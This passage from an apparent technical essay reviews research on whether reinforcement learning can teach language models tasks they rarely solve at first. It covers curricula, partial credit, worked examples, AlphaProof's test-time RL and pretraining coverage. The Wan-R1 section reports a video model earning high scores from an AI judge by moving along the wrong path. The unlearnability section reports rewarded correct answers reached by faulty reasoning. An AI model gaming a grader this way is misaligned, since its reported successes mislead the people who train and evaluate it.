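But ProRL doesn't show that duration alone made the difference. NVIDIA also took measures to keep the model's attempts varied and the training stable, including occasional resets. Nguyen and colleagues saw coverage shrink after 300 steps with an ordinary method, and their results don't suggest it would have recovered by step 2,000. ProRL's model was also small, which left it more room to improve than a large one would have had.

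Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, retested ordinary RL on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It lowered pass@256 by an average of only 0.5 percentage points. They then added a little help from a teacher. Before each of three rounds of RL, they had the model attempt every problem up to 256 times to find those it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They trained the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with RL.

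This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models. The teacher had to supply solutions to only about 60 problems, at 20 a round, while RL used thousands of problems. The result gives some support to both sides, because RL could build on new ways of reasoning once the model had seen a few examples, but ordinary RL on similar problems hadn't found them. In mathematics, it is easy to find a teacher that can solve problems slightly too hard for a small model. There may be no such teacher for the most capable models, or in a domain where nobody has written down solutions.

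## Tasks on which the model never succeeds at first

Most of the mathematics runs began with a model that could already solve some of its training problems. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the model could solve none of its training problems at the start. Every attempt failed a pass-or-fail check, so the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps and the model had nothing to learn from.

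The run doesn't establish Verma's conclusion that the model could not have learned the task even in principle. If each step used 32 questions with eight attempts at each, the model would have made about 40,000 attempts, and 40,000 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of one in 13,000. At that rate, the first success might have come within another hundred steps, although one success would have taught the model very little.

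If the model attempts each question 16 times, the chance of at least one success is about 15% when its success rate per attempt is 0.01, and 0.16% when the rate is 0.0001. With 48 questions per update, the model has a success to learn from on about seven questions per update at the higher rate, but on only one question every 13 updates, on average, at the lower rate. It barely changes in between.

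A reward of zero can also have more ordinary causes. When Verma first trained a model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every attempt before it finished. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3. Verma nearly stopped another run, with a larger model, when 70% of the steps showed zero reward, but the model was learning steadily from the other 30%.

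Verma now checks before training that some groups contain both successes and failures, and picks an easier task if none do. That makes sense on a small budget, but someone who needs the hard task solved has to get the first success some other way.

### A programming language no model had seen

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wanted tasks that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. They started from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots, each carrying a strip of coloured tape. A factory has only two kinds of working part. A puller removes the first colour on the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and a painter adds a colour to the end.

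Players of the original game draw their factories, so Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing them and explained it in the prompt. They also wrote templates that generate new puzzles in 14 families. Their main experiment used a family in which the factory must accept a robot only if the robot's tape contains a certain sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. They used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Before training, the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

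One of the model's failed answers was close to correct. The program tracked how much of the sequence it had matched, which is the right approach, but it rejected the robot at the first wrong colour instead of going back to look for the sequence further along. It would therefore reject red-blue-red-red-red, which contains the sequence.

The model already knew the idea behind the solution. In its failed answer, it tried to build a finite state machine, a standard topic in computer science that pretraining had evidently covered. The experiment therefore tests whether RL can get a model to apply a familiar idea correctly in an unfamiliar language. It provides less evidence about tasks for which the model has no relevant idea.

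### From partial credit to full marks

In each update, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles. Sun and colleagues first ran ordinary GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise, and the model made no progress.

They then rewarded each program with the share of tests it passed. This dense reward helped for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. A program can probably pass many tests without the right idea. For example, one that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct.

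Sun and colleagues then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model solved nearly all the test puzzles. They call this grokking, a term researchers had used for networks that memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly learn the general rule.

The rise may have been less sudden than it looks. If the success rate starts at one in 10,000, the model gets one success every 13 updates. Each success makes the next slightly more likely, so the rate can grow by a constant factor for a long time. Going from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold improvement but almost invisible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. Plotting the success rate on a logarithmic scale would make this early growth easier to see.

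The experiment used little compute. A thousand steps took about three days on 16 H100 GPUs, so the roughly 550 steps before the rise took about 630 GPU-hours. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours.

This is good evidence that a flat curve doesn't prove a task unlearnable. But the longer run worked only after the reward changed. The original reward might also have worked eventually, though nobody knows how long it would have taken. If the untrained model's success rate was one in ten million, its first success would have taken about 13,000 updates, or 39 days on the same hardware, whereas the 100 steps of partial credit took about seven hours.

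Partial credit is especially easy to give in programming. Minecraft's milestone rewards required someone to decide which items lead to a diamond, but here the developers only had to count how many tests passed, and they needed those tests anyway for the final score. The outside knowledge was in the tests, because whoever writes a test has to know the right result.

### Where partial credit was not enough

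The same method failed on a Manufactoria family in which the factory must add colours to the front of the tape. Painters can add colours only at the end, so the factory has to move the whole tape around, one colour at a time. The model's partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and none of its programs passed all the tests.

Sun and colleagues also tried easier puzzles in place of partial credit. They trained the model first on the simplest families, then on one of two intermediate families that were about equally hard, and finally on the sequence puzzles. The model mastered the sequence puzzles almost completely after training on intermediate puzzles about matching colour patterns, but made little progress when the intermediate puzzles involved treating the colours as binary numbers and comparing them. A developer who uses a curriculum therefore needs to know which easier task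 relies on the same idea as the hard one, and in a new domain that may be hard to tell.

Two other changes made the sudden rise happen sooner, but each had a drawback. Adding up to three earlier successes to each new group of attempts slowed the final stage of learning. Showing the model which tests it had failed, and letting it continue its answer, made training less stable.

The model occasionally solved the pattern-matching puzzles from the start and later mastered them, but further training eventually made its performance on them collapse.

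### How far the skill carried over

To test whether a skill learned this way transfers to altered tasks, Sun and colleagues used a different kind of problem, in which the model had to write a program that calculates where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. The model could already solve a few of the basic versions, so they didn't need to give partial credit. They trained it on 6,000 basic problems for 300 steps. Its success rate stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to around 70%.

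| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| New problems of the basic kind | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Two trained features combined, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | Near zero |

The model did well on the combinations, which it had almost never solved before training. Sun and colleagues think this is because a program can combine two features by merging the code for each. The model still couldn't solve problems that required a new approach. So the skill extended to similar problems, but the results don't suggest that training on one task would produce the first successes on a very different one.

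These tests also don't show how well the Manufactoria skill transfers, beyond new puzzles from the same family.

### Problems that earn rewards and still don't improve

Getting a first success may not be enough either. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that a model sometimes solved during training but never learned to solve reliably. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards.)

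The study used three models with between half a billion and 3 billion parameters. Each model was trained three times, and each run stopped when the score on a separate set of problems had levelled off. A problem counted as hard if the model solved it less than 10% of the time before training. A hard problem counted as unlearnable if the model still solved it less than 10% of the time after training, despite solving it at least once along the way. Problems were classed as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed.

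| Model | Hard problems it learned | Unlearnable | No success in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

Among the problems that earned rewards and gave consistent results, the models failed to learn about half.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model failed to learn some problems because it had too few successes on them. For each problem, they sampled up to 32 attempts and trained on one success and seven failures, reusing earlier successes where necessary. The model learned the learnable problems more slowly and still didn't learn the others. The gap between the two groups of problems remained when they used 64 attempts per group, trained the model directly on correct solutions, or loosened the limits that GRPO places on each update.

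Chen and colleagues then looked at how correct attempts at each problem would change the model's weights. Correct attempts at easy problems pushed the weights in similar directions, so progress on one problem helped with others. Correct attempts at an unlearnable problem pushed the weights in a direction that had little in common with any other problem's, even another unlearnable one's. For an unlearnable problem, K in the formula from Nguyen and colleagues would be close to zero. Training on other problems gives the model almost no help, so it has to learn the problem from its few correct attempts at it.

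Many of those successes also came from faulty reasoning. In one problem, which was to find the volume of a region in space, the model calculated the area of an irrelevant square as 256, multiplied it by an eighth without justification, and got 32, the correct answer. When GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers, it gave much lower marks on the unlearnable problems, and the gap widened during training. So even checking against an accurate answer key can produce false successes when correct reasoning is rare enough.

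The researchers also tried training the model on intermediate problems. For each unlearnable problem, GPT-5 wrote five similar ones and broke the original into smaller parts. The model learned the smaller parts easily but still couldn't solve the originals. It improved slightly after 60 training steps, but its scores on separate problems had already stopped rising or begun to fall, so it was probably memorising.

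"Unlearnable" is too strong a word for these problems, since one on which the model improved from 1% to 9% would still count as unlearnable. When Chen and colleagues kept training past their stopping point, the models suddenly started solving some of these problems but got worse at others. A longer run can therefore raise the reward on a difficult problem without teaching the model anything it can use elsewhere. All the models were also small, and larger ones might reason better from the start.

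The most promising remedy was continued pretraining before RL. Chen and colleagues examined two models whose developers had continued pretraining on another 20 billion tokens. In these models, hard problems pushed the weights in directions more similar to those of other problems. However, Chen and colleagues did not test whether RL could then teach the models to solve the hard problems.

In the Manufactoria experiment, one idea solves every sequence puzzle, so a success on one puzzle should help with all 742. This may be why the model went from a few early successes to mastering the puzzles, while successes on isolated mathematics problems did not lead to further improvement.

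### Worked examples in the prompt

A developer can also get early successes by showing the model how similar problems are solved. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, added two worked examples to about half of the training questions at the start of a run, then gradually removed them. At step t of a run with T steps, a question came with examples with probability

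0.5 × (1 − (t − 1)/(T − 1))

By the last step, the model gets no examples and has to answer the questions without them. Some questions come without examples from the beginning, to keep the model from depending on them.

Even a modest improvement from the examples can make a large difference to training. On a word-sorting task, a model with 3 billion parameters succeeded 1.3% of the time without examples and 8.7% with them, which raises the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains a success from about 19% to 77%. The model sorted 53.3% of the lists correctly after ordinary GRPO training and 75.7% after training with examples, with no examples in the test prompts.

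Another test of the method used Q, a programming language for financial databases with little public code. The starting model solved none of the test problems without examples and 0.4% with them. Ordinary RL raised its success rate to 5.0%, and RL with examples raised it to 26.3%. Both runs gave partial credit for each test passed, so the examples helped beyond any help from partial credit. Ordinary RL mostly taught the model to write valid Q. The share of valid programs rose from 3.1% to 89.1%, but few of them solved the problem. The model trained with examples wrote valid programs slightly less often but solved about five times as many problems.

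The method can also lower the success rate. With a different RL algorithm, the rate on a matrix puzzle fell from 8.7% to 1.7%, although the same examples had helped the untrained model with that puzzle. Agashe and colleagues suggest that the examples have to suit the task, but they don't yet have a reliable way to choose them.

The outside help consisted of only 20 solved problems for each puzzle and 50 working programs for Q. But GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, wrote the reasoning for the puzzle examples, and the Q model had already received extra pretraining on Q. The examples only work if the model knows enough to follow them and if someone or something can already solve the task.

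### Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

If examples in the prompt aren't enough, developers can train the model to imitate demonstrations before RL begins. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) did this with a video model that is given a picture of a maze and has to generate a video of an object moving from the start to the goal. The original model, Wan2.2, never produced the exact best path on any of five kinds of maze, and applying RL to it directly gave poor results. Liu and colleagues therefore started RL from a version already trained on videos of solved mazes.

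| Maze | Original model | After demonstrations | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0% | 33.3% | 61.1% |
| Irregular | 0% | 56.9% | 47.9% |
| With traps | 0% | 38.9% | 90.3% |
| Three-dimensional | 0% | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 0% | 4.2% | 30.6% |

On Sokoban, the demonstrations raised the share of videos that follow the best path exactly to only 4.2%, but a group of eight videos then contained an exact solution about 29% of the time. That gave RL enough successes to learn from. On irregular mazes, RL lowered the share of exact solutions.

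Liu and colleagues gave partial credit by making half of the reward depend on how many steps the model got right before its first mistake. The original model scored between 7% and 13% on this measure, so it had some partial success to build on. RL still did badly, which suggests that partial credit helps only if improving the partial score leads towards a full solution.

In another experiment, a separate AI model judged the videos. The video model learned to make the object move smoothly along the wrong path, and the judge gave these videos high scores. Such a judge can reward false successes, even though it looks like an easy way to get rewards when real successes are rare.

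The outside knowledge here was a set of demonstrations of the task, plus the correct path for every training maze, which the reward function compared with the model's answer. Software can produce both for mazes. For many other tasks, somebody would have to do the work and record it, which is impossible for an unsolved problem.

### AlphaProof: practising on variants of the problem

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, can work on a problem without a solution to imitate. It practises on related problems until it can solve the original (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

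AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests next steps based on what remains to be proved and estimates how hard the rest will be. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero then explores combinations of those steps.

A random network would almost never write a valid proof, so DeepMind first pretrained AlphaProof's network on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. For the main stage of RL, a language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean problems. Some translations changed a problem's meaning, but this did little harm because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so even a wrong translation was a valid exercise.

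The main stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days. If the trained system still can't prove a statement by searching, DeepMind can run a second stage of RL for that problem alone, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time RL:

1. A generator writes variants of the problem in Lean, up to millions of them, including simpler and more general versions. For a claim about all whole numbers, a simpler variant might cover only even numbers.
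2. AlphaProof tries to prove the variants. It can manage some of them, so it earns rewards even though it can't yet prove the original.
3. Training on those successes adapts the network to this kind of problem and brings harder variants within reach.
4. With luck, the adapted network can eventually prove the original.

AlphaProof may almost never solve a hard problem at first, but it can solve some variants of the problem and work up to the original. Motwani and colleagues arranged a similar progression by hand, training a model on short chains of problems before longer ones. AlphaProof's generator can produce the variants even for a problem it hasn't been shown how to solve.

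### What a proof costs

Hubert and colleagues tested both ways of spending more compute on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours on one chip, a 360-fold increase, let the model solve over 10% more of the problems in each set. Test-time RL solved another 15%, using up to hundreds of TPU-days per problem, several hundred times the compute of the 12-hour search. Many of the new solutions came within the first 50 TPU-days, and more appeared as training continued.

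AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem in the competition. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they solved four of the six problems, a result that Google DeepMind (2024) described as equal to a silver medal. The computation took several days, far longer than the contestants had.

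This is among the best evidence that more RL can solve problems a model can't solve at first. But at 300 TPU-days per problem, about 270 problems would use as much compute as the whole main stage of training. Someone might well use that much for an important theorem, but not for routine work.

AlphaProof learned from practising on variants of hard problems, while Chen and colleagues' models gained little from practising on problems similar to the ones they couldn't learn. AlphaProof may have done better because it had up to millions of variants rather than five, started from a much stronger system, and used Lean, which gives no reward for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but the last could matter a great deal, since correct answers reached by bad reasoning were common in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

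Test-time RL doesn't require a solution to the original problem, but it relies on other outside knowledge. People had written the proofs that AlphaProof first imitated and the million problems it trained on. They had also built Lean, which makes the rewards trustworthy. The generator must produce variants that are easier than the original problem but still relevant to it, and Hubert and colleagues found that the results depended on the quality and number of variants. In a domain where nobody can produce such variants or check the answers, extra chips would help little because the model would have little useful to train on.

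## How much pretraining a domain needs before reinforcement learning works

AlphaProof's network trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics before it began proving theorems, but its success doesn't show how much of that text it needed. For most language models, outsiders don't know what the pretraining text contained. Some researchers therefore compare domains that pretraining probably covered to different degrees. Others pretrain small models themselves, so that they control what the models learn before RL begins.

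### Common and rare domains

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran RL on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using problems from six domains. Mathematics, programming and science are common in pretraining text, while logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a program does without running it) are probably rarer. Each run used 3,000 problems from a single domain, and the researchers then tested the model on all six.

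The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even after RL on other domains. They improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless RL had used problems from those domains, although the larger model made modest gains on tables without such training.

Cheng and colleagues then trained a model of each size on about 92,000 problems from all six domains, which took roughly 11,500 GPU-hours per model. They compared the smaller model with three that other teams had trained from the same base model with RL, mostly on mathematics and science.

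| Test | Domain | RL on all six domains | Three models with narrower RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra Puzzle | Logic | 39.4 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| ARC-AGI | Logic | 3.3 | 0 to 0.8 |
| CodeI/O | Simulation | 15.6 | 5.1 to 7.1 |
| CruxEval-I | Simulation | 61.7 | 56.3 to 69.4 |
| CruxEval-O | Simulation | 71.3 | 56.5 to 65.9 |
| HiTab | Tables | 74.2 | 50.4 to 54.4 |
| FinQA | Tables | 34.7 | 34.3 to 37.6 |

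The widest gap is on Zebra Puzzle, where a list of clues determines the one correct arrangement and partly correct answers earn partial credit. The other teams' training on mathematics hardly helped their models with these puzzles, no matter how many steps it ran.

The broader model did best on all four tests with problems like those it had trained on (Zebra Puzzle, ARC-AGI, CodeI/O and HiTab), but on only one of the three tests from CruxEval and FinQA, whose problems it had not trained on. Training on one kind of table question therefore didn't reliably help with another, and "RL of its own" may have to refer to something narrower than a domain.

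Cheng and colleagues suggest that the common domains gained more easily because pretraining had already taught the model a lot about them. They didn't measure this, and differences in difficulty could explain part of the pattern. RL on other domains helped much more on easy math test sets than on AIME competition problems. ARC-AGI and CodeI/O had some of the lowest starting scores, so they may have been harder to improve because the tasks were difficult, whether or not they were rare in pretraining.

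During the 7-billion-parameter run, pass@k at the largest k tested fell sharply for about 160 steps while pass@1 rose. After that, both rose slowly. Somebody who stopped the run at step 160 would have concluded that RL only narrows what a model can do. Longer training doesn't guarantee a recovery, though, because Nguyen and colleagues had seen pass@256 on mathematics keep falling after 300 steps.

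### Starting reinforcement learning early

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch at Harvard so they could control what it learned. About a fifth of its 50 billion training tokens were high-quality mathematics. The researchers saved copies of the model during pretraining and ran RL on each until its score stopped improving.

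RL began to work surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of the school-level problems in GSM8K, even with eight worked examples in the prompt. After RL, it solved about 18% with no examples. If the data mixture stayed the same throughout pretraining, those 4 billion tokens included about 800 million tokens of mathematics.

Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, before reinforcement learning (RL). Bansal and colleagues compared this sequence with RL alone, using one worked solution per question for the fine-tuning. With at least about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, RL alone matched the usual sequence on GSM8K, although it used only the final answers and a small reward for correct formatting.

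With fewer than 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the outcome also depended on the random seed. Some runs failed to improve, and the 18% comes from a run that succeeded. For the 4-billion-token copy, a successful and an unsuccessful run had almost the same reward curve during training, and only tests on separate questions showed that the unsuccessful run had learned very little.

RL alone did less well on MATH, a set of competition problems. It improved the model but performed worse than the usual sequence at every stage of pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, using a model four times as large and training on 10 billion extra tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. The compute figures below assume 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

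| Pretraining | Compute (FLOP) | Improvement from RL on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 3 × 10^20 | The baseline |
| 4 billion parameters, same text | 1.2 × 10^21 | No larger |
| 1 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens added | 3.6 × 10^20 | Much larger |

The larger model scored higher than the small one both before and after RL, but RL improved it no more than it improved the small model. The extra text made RL far more effective and took only a fifteenth of the additional pretraining compute that the larger model required.

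A plausible reason is that the larger model was trained on the same text, so it learned much the same methods and applied them somewhat better. The extra text contained more of the methods that the competition problems require. Over a billion of the added tokens were solutions to problems in the style of MATH, so this was close to training for the test. The experiment also had no model trained on 10 billion extra tokens of ordinary text, so it can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of training on more text.

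More attempts per question didn't make up for a weak starting model. To imitate a model from early in pretraining, Bansal and colleagues gave a finished model questions it rarely solved, with either 5 or 64 attempts at each. Both runs reached similar final scores, but the run with 5 attempts used much less compute. This seems to conflict with the experiments in *IsoCompute Playbook*, where runs with more attempts per question kept improving for longer. The two teams used different models and problems, and Bansal and colleagues tried only two group sizes, so it would be rash to choose between the two results.

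Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported to supervised fine-tuning before RL. In their experiments, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly when RL followed fine-tuning, but both rose when RL started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. However, they counted at most 32 attempts, and some of Yue and colleagues' base models caught up with the RL-trained versions only after many more.

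### The smallest exposure that was enough

Even in the Harvard experiment, a fifth of the text was mathematics from the start. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied what happens when a domain is almost absent. They wrote software to generate arithmetic word problems so they could control exactly what a small, 100-million-parameter model trained on.

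Each problem had a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and a number of arithmetic operations. The same calculation could appear in any setting. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the result were right.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained the model on 10 billion tokens. The pretraining problems in setting A had up to 20 operations. Those in setting B had only two, and the researchers varied how common these were. They then trained the model with RL on 200,000 problems of up to 20 operations, half in each setting.

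RL failed to teach the model to solve problems in setting B when B made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, RL taught the model to solve B problems with 20 operations, and the model's pass@128 rose by up to 60 percentage points. A few very simple B examples were enough because the model could already do long calculations in setting A.

The smallest sufficient exposure in this experiment therefore lies somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. We can't apply that percentage to a large model, because Zhang and colleagues used only one size of corpus. Their results don't show whether the domain's share of the corpus matters or the absolute amount of text. One percent of their 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, equivalent to perhaps 750 long books, and many domains already have that much text. One percent of the 10^13 tokens that Ord estimates for GPT-4 is 100 billion tokens, or 750,000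 books, far more than most specialised domains have.

The failure at 0.1% was also observed at only one RL budget. Nobody continued that run for ten or a hundred times as long, so Douglas could fairly object that it hadn't had enough compute.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the setting familiar and made the problems longer. After pretraining on problems of 2 to 10 operations, the model occasionally solved problems of 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved longer ones. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20. The largest gain was 42 points. The gains disappeared when the RL training problems were much too hard for the model.

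RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems of 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues conclude, in line with the ProRL results, that RL adds ability only where pretraining left room for improvement. A ceiling effect could also explain their own result, since the model's pass@128 on these problems was already close to 100%.

### Coverage and what it costs to lack it

Theorists use the term "coverage" for the probability that a pretrained model assigns to good answers. On this view, the extra mathematics at Harvard and the simple problems in setting B both made good answers likely enough for RL to find.

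Foster and colleagues' coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. For their lower bound, they assume that each answer has d numerical features and that training can change the answers' probabilities only through a weighted sum of those features. They also assume that training maximises reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, and that the algorithm can learn about the model only by sampling answers from the original or any trained version.

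Suppose such an algorithm guarantees a nearly optimal result whenever the coverage coefficient is at most C. Foster and colleagues prove that it must either get scores for at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is hopeless for text, or draw at least about this many samples:

min(e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C)

The two exponential terms matter when there are few features or a heavy penalty. With β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, both terms are about 70 billion, so for any coefficient below that, the bound is C, up to a constant factor.

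In the proof, one question has a single good answer, hidden from the algorithm. The algorithm can guess which setting of the model's weights would make that answer common, but there are exponentially many settings to try. Otherwise it has to keep sampling until the answer turns up, which takes about 1/p samples on average, as worked out earlier.

Foster and colleagues also show that a better training objective alone isn't enough. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm that explores only by sampling from policies in their simplified class can be efficient in both the number of answers it scores and its running time. Their own efficient method does extra work when generating answers, sampling many from the base model and choosing which ones to score.

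Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied where coverage comes from. For a reference policy that gives good answers, they define

Cov_N = the probability that an answer drawn from the reference is at least N times less likely under the pretrained model

so a small number is good. Suppose the reference gives a particular proof half the time and the model gives it once in a thousand attempts. The ratio is 500, so this proof counts as missing at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that a small Cov_N is both necessary and sufficient for success when a developer samples about N answers and keeps the best. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

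They find that predicting the next token tends to improve coverage of whatever the training text contains, so it can't be expected to help with a task the text doesn't include. More pretraining doesn't always help. In a test on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's average prediction error kept falling. A developer who picks the saved version of the model with the lowest prediction error may therefore pick a poor one for RL.

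### Newer results on policy gradients

GRPO and PPO are policy-gradient methods, which means that they adjust the weights directly to make rewarded answers more likely. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse a simplified language model trained this way. If the base model gives the correct answer probability α, a version of policy gradient can raise that to 1 − ε with about

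(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

scored answers, where γ measures how clearly the right tokens stand out from the wrong ones. With a target of 99%, this is 200/γ² when α is 1%. When α is one in a million, it is about 1,000,000/γ², and nearly all of the cost comes from the weak start.

Those figures apply to questions the base model has a reasonable chance of answering correctly. For other questions, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that when training uses only final scores, the number of scored answers needed can grow exponentially with answer length.

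Good coverage at the start isn't always enough. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example where the coverage coefficient starts at no more than 6, meaning the base model is at most six times less likely than the best policy to give a good answer. Coverage then gets worse as policy-gradient training raises the average reward. As a result, the number of updates needed to get within ε of the best possible reward and stay there is exponential in 1/√ε. Reducing the shortfall from 1% to 0.01% makes that exponent ten times larger. A penalty for drifting from the base model doesn't prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues measured a similar pattern in real models, whose average scores rose while they lost the ability to solve some problems.

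These theorems concern models much simpler than the ones developers train. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, calls the settings "stylized" and leaves a realistic account of how much data this kind of RL needs to future work.

### Do the worst cases describe real tasks?

A lower bound of this type proves that at least one task is as hard as the formula implies, but typical tasks may be easier. In Foster and colleagues' proof, a wrong guess gives no hint about the hidden answer. Some real tasks are similar. A model that has never seen the name of a function in a company's private software can only guess it, and a near miss produces the same error message as a wild guess.

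Most tasks are easier than this, often because they have many acceptable answers. If a thousand programs would solve a problem and the model produces each one once in a billion attempts, it succeeds once in a million attempts, and the bound falls by a factor of a thousand.

Foster and colleagues also define a coefficient that compares the two policies one step at a time. An answer of 100 tokens can have a step-by-step coefficient of 2 and a whole-answer coefficient of 2^100, about 10^30. Their piece-by-piece method, mentioned earlier and presented as a proof of concept, depends on the step-by-step coefficient and needs scores only for complete answers. It must be able to restart from any partial answer, which is easy with text. It also assumes that the best policy has the same simple step-by-step form as the base model, so that what the algorithm learns about one partial answer applies to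 others.

Partial rewards help in a similar way. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that scoring each step avoids the exponential dependence on length, and the training needed then depends on how well the base model covers individual tokens. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* also describes earlier proofs that hints can make an exponential search manageable, and that a mixture of easy and hard problems can let a model progress from the easy ones to the hard ones. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a run on puzzles made no progress until it received partial credit for passed tests.

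The worst-case bounds are therefore poor predictors for tasks with good intermediate scores or easier versions. But these help only when the model already has the component skills. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, problems in setting B had the same structure as problems the model could solve in setting A, and RL included easy ones. RL still failed when the model had 0.1% exposure to B. If one indispensable step is missing, step-by-step coverage can be as bad as coverage of the whole answer.

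### Adding text, adding demonstrations or running longer

Zhang and colleagues compared text with RL at roughly equal compute. They took the model that had trained on problems of up to 10 operations and gave it more training on problems of 11 to 14. The extra text contained complete solutions, and the model learned to predict it as in pretraining. (Developers call this stage mid-training.) To put RL on the same scale, they converted its cost into tokens of text:

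equivalent tokens = 5/3 × problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt

An RL token takes more compute than a token of text because the model has to generate it as well as learn from it. A fixed amount of compute was divided between text and RL in different proportions.

On new problems of 11 to 14 operations, using all of the budget for text, or 80% for text and 20% for RL, worked better than using most or all of it for RL. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, a little text followed by a lot of RL worked best. A combination of text and RL scored 10.8 points higher than RL alone on these harder problems. The text gave the model practice that took little compute at longer chains of operations it already knew, and RL then extended this skill to lengths that neither the text nor the RL problems had included.

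The budgets may not have been quite equal. The all-text run used 1 billion tokens, while the published settings for the all-RL run come to about 2.1 billion by the formula above. If so, RL had the larger budget, although the 2.1 billion figure may be too high because the formula counts every attempt at its maximum length. The solutions cost nothing in this experiment because a program wrote them.

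Training a large model on domain text takes very little compute. The model in the earlier example uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Training it on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, the same as generating 30,000 attempts. At a success rate of one in 10,000, about three of those attempts would succeed. If suitable text already exists, a developer should nearly always train on it before running RL for longer.

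The answer changes if people have to write the text. A hundred million tokens is about 75 million words. At 500 words an hour and the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its Minecraft players, writing them would cost $3 million, and experts charge more. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the same money pays for about a billion RL attempts. This estimate leaves out the cost of updates and assumes unrealistically efficient generation. RL is the better purchase if one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, since that gives 100,000 successes, but a success rate of one in a billion gives only about one.

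A model rarely needs 100 million new tokens to get started. People could write the 60 or so solutions that Cai and colleagues took from a teacher, or the 50 working programs that Agashe and colleagues used for the Q language, for a few thousand dollars at most. In Minecraft, about $2,000 of recorded play would have been enough to make the free videos usable for training. If somebody can do the task, a small set of demonstrations is therefore worth trying before any large increase in RL.

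Demonstrations can also replace RL when they are plentiful. Bansal and colleagues' data included an average of 23 solutions per question. On pass@8 and pass@32, a model trained only to imitate all of these solutions beat the model trained only by RL. The imitation training took a few hours, while RL took several days. RL did better on pass@1 than imitation training with one solution per question.

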